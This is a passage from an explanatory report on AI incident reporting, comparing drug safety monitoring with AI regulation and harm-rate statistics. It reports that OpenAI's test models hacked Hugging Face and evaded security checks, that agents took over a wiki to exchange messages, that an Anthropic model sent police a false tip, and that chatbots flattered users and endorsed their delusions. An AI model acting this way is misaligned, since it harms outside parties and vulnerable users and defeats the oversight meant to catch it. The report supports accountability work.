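| Who interpreted it? | OpenAI | OpenAI; courts may do so later | OpenAI's on-call and security staff | Anthropic, with a METR inquiry to follow |
| Who could act? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI; Hugging Face on its own systems | Anthropic and Irregular |
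| What did the company disclose? | A detailed account a week after launch | Much of it emerged through the press | Its role, five days after the victim's disclosure | Three incidents within a week of finding them, the fourth in September |

The testing incidents are more like a laboratory accident that injures people next door, because the victims were not customers and had not agreed to take part. The incidents also don't show that the safeguards on released models fail. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main attacks. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the conditions in which ChatGPT runs.

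Even so, the testing incidents are useful evidence of whether a company notices what is in its own records and tells someone who can act on it. A developer that misses a break-in lasting many hours might also miss a subtler harm spread over millions of ordinary conversations.

The harm also became visible at different speeds in the two ChatGPT cases. Many users noticed the flattery within a weekend, and OpenAI could restore the old version at once. A delusion may take weeks of conversation to develop, and other people may complain before the person affected does.

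AI developers have one great advantage over drug companies, which is that they can search their records for events nobody reported at the time. Anthropic could go back through 481 million records for such an event, whereas a drug company can't recover the details of a rash that no doctor wrote down. But a search like this finds only what the company kept and thought to look for, and Anthropic did not look until after an accident at another company prompted it to.

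### Voluntary disclosure

The AI companies were often more open than the drug companies in the earlier cases. Bayer, for example, decided not to publish a trial because it showed too much muscle damage. Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents quiet, since the victims it reached had not noticed them, but it told those victims. It later published a harsher judgement of its own models, along with the full record of the worst incident for others to study. It also agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information with the investigators. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate how its models had behaved, and the two groups published their own report.

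Hugging Face disclosed before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. This openness might have spread much less if the first victim had not noticed the intrusion or had chosen to say nothing.

Publishing these reports had legal consequences, whether or not the law required publication. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Companies that expect such consequences may be less willing to search their records. Roche similarly argued that the prospect of a fine changes how a company deals with inspectors. But publicity about safety can also benefit a developer. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

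### Anthropic's delay and its pause on releases

The best evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for safety is a set of decisions that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

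Anthropic's pause on releases is a separate measure and closer to drug safety, because the company held back a product that was ready for sale after judging its safety measures inadequate. It stopped the general release of new frontier models because it found that its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it continued testing, according to CyberScoop. Nineteen months earlier, OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-4o despite doubts, although those doubts were vaguer.

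*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. As a trial, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which is much longer than the trial.

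It is hard to tell how much these decisions cost. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. A single day's price has many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Some critics had objected to the company well before the delay. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares went on sale.

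Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices spread because other companies see them attract staff and customers. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that competition also pushes companies towards lower standards. He has therefore also proposed legislation that could let a federal centre decide when a developer must pause. No such law exists yet, so Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.

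## Who must monitor and report on AI models after release?

AI developers must monitor their own models and report the most serious incidents to a government body, but the law is newer and much narrower than drug law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force in December 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a company to appoint a safety officer or separate safety staff from sales. Companies that follow a voluntary European code can go further by appointing a senior safety executive who does not run research or product development.

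### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with a sensitive purpose and for the general-purpose models that many systems run on. If a software company uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool is a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, known as Annex III. The software company is the provider of that system, and Anthropic is the provider of the model.

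Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents in which the system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act leaves many of these terms vague, and companies have complained that they cannot build a reporting process around them.

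*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the time limits for reporting as two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. The duty to report begins once the provider has established that its system caused the harm or that a causal link is reasonably likely. American drug law sets no such condition. The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

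These duties will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. An amendment to the Act, its first major one according to Faegre Drinker (2026), came into force in summer 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights now starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter that kept its start date of August 2026, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed.

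### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for the models themselves are already in force. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce the model's risks and secure it against theft. It must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

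The Act does not define "undue delay", but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for reporting. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also sets two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is solved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code. A company that has not signed must still obey Article 55, but must show its compliance another way.

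Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and access for outside evaluators. To find serious incidents, companies can also search news stories, police reports, social media and published research, much as drug companies search medical journals. Automated monitors are not enough by themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

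If a user dies after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, the death could count as a serious incident in the EU, because the definition includes indirect harm. The developer would first have to learn of the death and then accept that its chatbot might have contributed. Both steps depend on people inside the company, as they do when a doctor's report reaches a drug company.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

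The AI Office can only request a recall, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. A developer might still prefer the fine if a recall would cost it more than 3 per cent of its turnover. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Dublin, was partly right when he told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market and that fines are the most it can impose.

### State laws in the US

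California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
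- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. The suicide of one chatbot user would probably fall outside all four clauses, unless the developer had also lost control of the model. A drug company would have to report a comparable death within 15 days.

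SB 53 also makes some of a company's own promises enforceable. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind the law is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

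California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

New York and Illinois followed California. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's Act tied safety incidents to much greater harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, before lawmakers adopted California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same words, so an event that falls outside California's definition should also fall outside the other two.

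### The White House task force

The federal government has asked developers for more than the states have, but so far has no obvious way to enforce this. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

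The next day three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It applies when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and thereby compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The guidance also covers near misses, and recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause of an incident before they restart a system. Its definitions fit the incidents of 2026 far better than California's do, but compliance is voluntary.

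| | What must the company report? | How soon? | To whom? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (in practice probably from December 2027) | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
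| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | The state, which is creating an AI office in its Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
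| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | None announced |

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception clause could apply.

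In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each condition in that clause in the week after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but could not tell whether the models had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it, which was arguably the case because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because a theft of test answers that did little financial damage is far less serious than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses.

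Later evidence makes the deception more plausible. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research found the models had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans. But this does little to show that the last condition holds, and all the conditions must hold at once.

The clause also requires a company to understand an incident before it knows whether it must report it. It may take weeks to establish whether a model deceived anyone and what that implies about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this kind of knowledge. Under drug law, the report comes first and the judgement of cause afterwards. The state would have learned little even from a mandatory Californian report, since the law requires little more than a date and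 a short summary.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, earlier wrote a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. Newsom has since published recommendations to widen incident reporting and let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the recommendations are not yet law.

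### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This doesn't show whether OpenAI was required to do so, because a company facing a new regulator may report out of caution. Lawyers disagree about the duty to report.

The argument against a duty starts with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 55 applies to models on the market, and this test was internal and the model unreleased. OpenAI states that the main cause was a research model meant only for internal use.

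However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and it was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out. The exemption covers testing before a model's release, so it should not cover a test of a model that customers are already using. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested had fewer safeguards than the one it sold, or that Sol's role was minor. The Act is unclear about how different a version must be to count as another model.

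Even the unreleased model might count as being on the market. The Commission told MLex that internal use could amount to market placement and that it would decide case by case. One of the Act's recitals supports this. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. That exemption would be hard to apply to a model that breaks into another company's servers, because its use is hard to call purely internal.

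The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI planned a closed test, but its models' actions turned it into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts to operate in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, because case-by-case decisions do not give companies legal certainty.

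The harm also had to be serious. It is unclear whether the theft of code and passwords counts as "serious harm to property". The Code is clearer because it has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had agreed to follow the Code, so it would have been awkward for the company to argue that the break-in was too minor to report.

OpenAI probably did have to report the incident, mainly because a released model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. If only the research model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it. The most capable models are often unreleased, and developers test them with the fewest safeguards, so this reporting gap covers some of the riskiest work.

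OpenAI has not treated every incident as reportable. In May its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, and outside researchers allege that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says it could not confirm this. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, 2026). In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages there. TNW says OpenAI filed a report on this incident, but Euractiv says it did not. Reports to the AI Office are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check.

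The AI Office has also used its power to demand information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. A company that doesn't report an incident may therefore still have to explain it if the Commission hears of it from someone else.

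### When does the deadline start?

Most of these time limits start when the company learns of an incident. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a time limit that starts at discovery would not have included that time.

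Drug companies, like AI developers, have an incentive to discover harms late. Regulators limit it by starting the 15-day reporting period when any employee learns of a reaction. That rule is harder to apply to AI, because a developer may store a complete record of a model's misconduct within seconds, but months may pass before an employee reads it. If only an employee's knowledge counts, a company that searches its logs less will have fewer incidents to report. If storing a record counted as knowing about the incident, every developer would always be in breach, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of records within 15 days.

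It can also be unclear which event a company has discovered. OpenAI's security team opened a formal incident on 5 July, after the models had moved through the company's own network. If that movement was a reportable breach, the Code's five-day deadline was 10 July. If the five days began only when investigators linked the company's models to Hugging Face on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July.

### Does any of these laws require a safety officer?

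The AI Act has no equivalent of the EU's qualified person for drug safety. The closest provision is Article 54, which requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it sells a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This duty to report is unusually strong, but the representative can be a firm, does not have to monitor the model, and may know only what the developer chooses to send.

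SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance in the published framework, but not to adopt any particular structure. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and regularly update officers and directors on the reports it receives. The drug rules have no protection this specific for the qualified person. New York and Illinois built their laws on SB 53, so those laws are unlikely to offer a model for a German-style rule on independence from sales. California has also passed AB 1405, which sets independence standards for outside AI auditors but not for a company's own safety staff.

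The Code of Practice requires signatories to divide four responsibilities among their boards, executives and staff: overseeing risk management, managing risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking whether it is adequate, which is done by auditors or similar staff. A company can meet this requirement by following a suggested allocation, in which a board committee oversees risk management, executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own work creates, and at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work. The monitoring executive must not also run activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research or product development.

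This is almost the reverse of the Japanese and German drug rules, which name sales but not research. The difference makes some sense, because a drug's sales department can suppress a report of harm but does not alter the drug, whereas an AI research team can create a new danger with each training run. Since the Code does not name sales, its wording would let a chief risk officer also be responsible for revenue. However, it does call for incentives and enough independence to keep assessments unbiased, which would be hard to reconcile with a sales bonus. The allocation is only one way to meet a voluntary commitment, so a company can choose another.

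### Who can stop a release?

Within these limits, each developer decides who may approve or block a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, not an OpenAI executive.

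The drug laws of the EU, Germany and Japan give no officer a comparable statutory veto over sales. But the framework focuses on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. The flattering GPT-4o update fell into none of these categories, and it reached users within weeks of the framework's publication. A committee that meets occasionally also depends on staff to report problems, and in June 2026 the warnings about the message board reached only the people on call.

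Anthropic has a role closer to that of a qualified person. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of overseeing the policy, approving training and release decisions, and handling staff reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive both had to agree that safeguards were good enough for a release, and they shared their reasons with the board and a body of outside trustees before going ahead. In October 2024, however, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A chief science officer understands the models well but is also responsible for the research that produces them. Under the Code's suggested allocation, he could manage the risks but could not be the executive who monitors how well the company does so.

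Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 provided for internal councils to review and approve the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, led one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Under Microsoft's framework from the same month, staff assessed the model and made a recommendation, and the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision. The framework also required internal audit and board oversight. Neither document gave an outsider the power that Kolter's committee has at OpenAI.

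All four policies cover approving a release in more detail than reversing one. The drug cases suggest that reversing a release is harder, because by then the company has customers, revenue and a public position to defend. A company can also rewrite a policy that becomes inconvenient, although SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes, and the reasons for them, within 30 days.

OpenAI has since added a process for incidents that the law may not cover. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which models behave in unintended ways, along with reports on six such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new way for staff to report these problems internally. The value of this internal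 channel will depend on whether the people who receive the reports can also stop the work.

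## Can drug signal detection be adapted to AI usage data?

Drug regulators usually know how many people reported a reaction but not how many took the medicine, so they can't calculate how often the reaction is reported per user. This is easier for an AI developer whose model runs on its own servers, because it can count all conversations as well as those that look harmful. But the developer relies on software to find the harmful conversations. When that software or the model changes, the count can rise even if the amount of harm stays the same.

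### Who can calculate a rate?

A few developers have published rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It gives the same figure for possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07 per cent for possible psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15 per cent would be over 1.2 million people a week. These figures measure distress among users, including many who would have been distressed without ChatGPT.

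Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, measured the model's own behaviour more directly. They rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of them (about 1 in 1,300), for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048 per cent, the user seemed to have accepted a false belief. The second figure is probably too low, since people who act on bad advice don't always come back to say so.

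Other published figures are counts with nothing to compare them to. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police and other authorities in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave neither the number of users nor a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which numbers it will contain.

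OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material and child endangerment show how misleading a count can be. OpenAI says it sent a US clearing house 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. The number of images and other items in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that such increases can reflect changes in automated moderation or in the criteria for reporting, and that OpenAI had expanded its capacity to review cases in late 2024. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

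Outsiders can't recalculate any of these figures, because the companies hold the records. Even a developer may have only some of the information about how its model is used. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) explains that this information is spread among the companies that host models, the companies that build products on them, and the users. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer gets no logs.

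### An increase that may not be real

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot. In the week before the update, a classifier flags 100 of 50 million conversations as harmful. In the week after, it flags 160 of 50 million. The rate has risen from 2 to 3.2 per million, a ratio of 1.6. Unlike the proportional reporting ratio for medicines, this ratio accounts for how much people used the product.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A simple Poisson model assumes that flagged conversations are rare, independent events. If the update made no difference, each of the 260 was equally likely to fall in either week, so the expected number is 130 per week, with a standard deviation of √(260 × ½ × ½), or about 8. The count of 160 is 3.7 standard deviations above that. A gap this large would arise by chance in about 2 of every 10,000 comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio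 is 1.25 to 2.05.

But no classifier finds every harmful conversation. Its recall, or detection rate, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The true number is therefore:

harmful conversations = flagged conversations × precision ÷ recall

This example assumes for simplicity that every flag is correct. If recall rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the 100 flags before the update imply 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 harmful conversations, and the 160 flags after it imply 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200. If recall stayed at 50 per cent, the number of harmful conversations rose from 200 to 320. The Poisson calculation gives the same result in both cases, because it tests only whether chance explains the difference in flags.

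Recall can change even if the classifier stays the same. For example, the new model might encourage delusions in blunter language, which the classifier recognises more easily. A slight increase in false alarms could also explain the rise, since an extra 1.2 per million among 50 million conversations would account for all 60 additional flags. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its future rates may not be comparable with its past ones.

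The assumption of independence can also fail. If each affected user had four flagged conversations, the comparison is between 25 users and 40. The ratio is still 1.6, but its confidence interval widens to 0.97 to 2.64, which is compatible with no change.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

If the developer replaced the classifier and the model at the same time, it can run both classifiers on the stored conversations from both weeks, because the two explanations predict different results.

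| Flagged conversations | Detection improved, harm unchanged | Harm increased, detection unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, week before | 100 | 100 |
| New classifier, week before | 160 | 100 |
| Old classifier, week after | 100 | 160 |
| New classifier, week after | 160 | 160 |

This check fails if the new model's wording made harm easier to spot, because the old classifier would then flag 160 in the second week as well. The developer would have to measure recall separately for each model. Reading random unflagged conversations is impractical, because with 100 missed cases among 50 million, a reviewer would have to read about 500,000 to find one. It is much quicker to run the classifier on 200 conversations from each model, chosen from those experts have already judged harmful, and count how many it catches. At 50 per cent recall it should catch about 100, and at 80 per cent about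 160. These test conversations must resemble real ones, or the test will overestimate recall.

The developer can also keep a random group of users on the old model for another week. If flags rise in both groups, the main cause is something other than the update, perhaps a new classifier or a news story. If flags rise only among users on the new model, either the model is doing more harm or its harm is easier to detect, and the recall test can help determine which.

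A developer that chooses its checks after seeing the data can stop when one produces a reassuring result. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before release, with a baseline, alert thresholds and criteria for returning to an earlier version.

Someone also has to confirm that the classifier was running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap in filtering. An absence of flags in those chats would not have been evidence that they were safe.

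### What counts as an event?

Well before these rates appeared, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI in healthcare adopt five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard terms, assessment of causes, and publication of known harms. Standard terms are harder to devise for a general chatbot than for a medical device. Drug safety staff can code jaundice from a dictionary, but no equally settled vocabulary exists for a conversation that leaves someone more isolated.

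In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid the problem by counting what the chatbot does. They argue that logs cannot reveal psychological harm directly, because it may develop over many conversations and depends on the person. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, such as claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as better than human company, or promising always to agree with the user. Their best system for detecting these behaviours had an average precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 76 per cent on responses that a person had labelled.

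Those figures come from one annotator and a test set that the researchers deliberately filled with examples of the behaviours. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where the behaviours are rarer. When Akpinar and colleagues applied the system to real conversations, they checked only flagged responses, so they could not estimate how many cases it missed or how common the behaviours were.

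Experts also disagree about individual cases. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Warning signs may also be spread over several conversations that each look harmless, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains. Counting conversations would miss such a case, but to count users instead, the developer would have to link each person's chats.

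Misuse needs to be counted separately from malfunction. A rise in requests for help with fraud reflects a change in a chatbot's users, while a rise in the share it grants reflects a change in the model or its safeguards. If it grants 50 of 1,000 such requests one month and 100 of 2,000 the next, the number of harmful answers has doubled, but the model refuses as reliably as before. Sharma and colleagues excluded users with malicious intent from their analysis, so their rates are of little use for measuring misuse.

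### When the user was already unwell

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Reports like these are much like spontaneous reports about a medicine and have the same limits.

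Previous mental illness was mentioned in 32.4 per cent of the reports. The true share may be higher, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experience, the share was 54.7 per cent. An existing illness makes it hard to judge whether the chatbot contributed to the harm in any single case, but it doesn't rule that out, since chatbots may harm vulnerable people most.

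Balendran and colleagues suggest a counterpart to stopping and restarting a drug, which is to try to reproduce an AI system's error and then remove or change parts of the system to find the one responsible. A developer can replay a conversation repeatedly with the old model and the new one, which no physician can do with a patient. If only the new model endorses a user's delusion, the update probably caused that response, but this doesn't show that the response caused the user's illness. To investigate that, the developer would need to compare what happened to similar users of each version, and its logs rarely record whether someone went to hospital.

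### Which version was it?

Balendran and colleagues want each case report to include the version of the AI system, much as a drug report includes the batch number. For a chatbot, the report would need to record the model's name as well as the standing instructions, safety filters and memory of earlier chats, all of which can change its behaviour. By October 2025 OpenAI was also moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a single conversation might involve two models.

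Without such records, a trend over time is hard to explain. Most of the harms with a known date in Morrin and colleagues' reports began in the second and third quarters of 2025. OpenAI had released its flattering GPT-4o update that April, but it also gave ChatGPT memory across chats that month, and the number of users was growing. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distorted beliefs and decisions in user-rated conversations rose after May 2025, around the release of two new Claude models. They do not attribute the rise to the models, because the kind of people who leave ratings or users' trust in AI may also have changed.

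### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not put in a report to a drug regulator. Sharma and colleagues therefore used Clio, a tool in which AI models classify conversations and summarise them in groups, so researchers need not read individual chats. This limited them to examining single conversations, so they could not follow a user whose beliefs grew stranger over several weeks. Akpinar and colleagues assess only the chatbot's side of the conversation.

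Deleting chats quickly also protects users, but it prevents the developer from running an old classifier on them later. Giving the logs to a regulator would let outsiders check the rates, though Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom. An outside auditor could at least test a classifier's recall with prepared conversations, without seeing users' chats.

### Estimating a trend from outside

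Researchers without access to logs have tried to estimate harm rates from public sources. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events to count and over what period. It then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if neither is rising. The framework leaves the trend unclassified if the evidence is too weak.

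Their main example concerns Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The trend still counts as mitigating because the share of harmful responses fell from 60 to 33 per cent. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 per cent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent and "escalating" 9.8 per cent.

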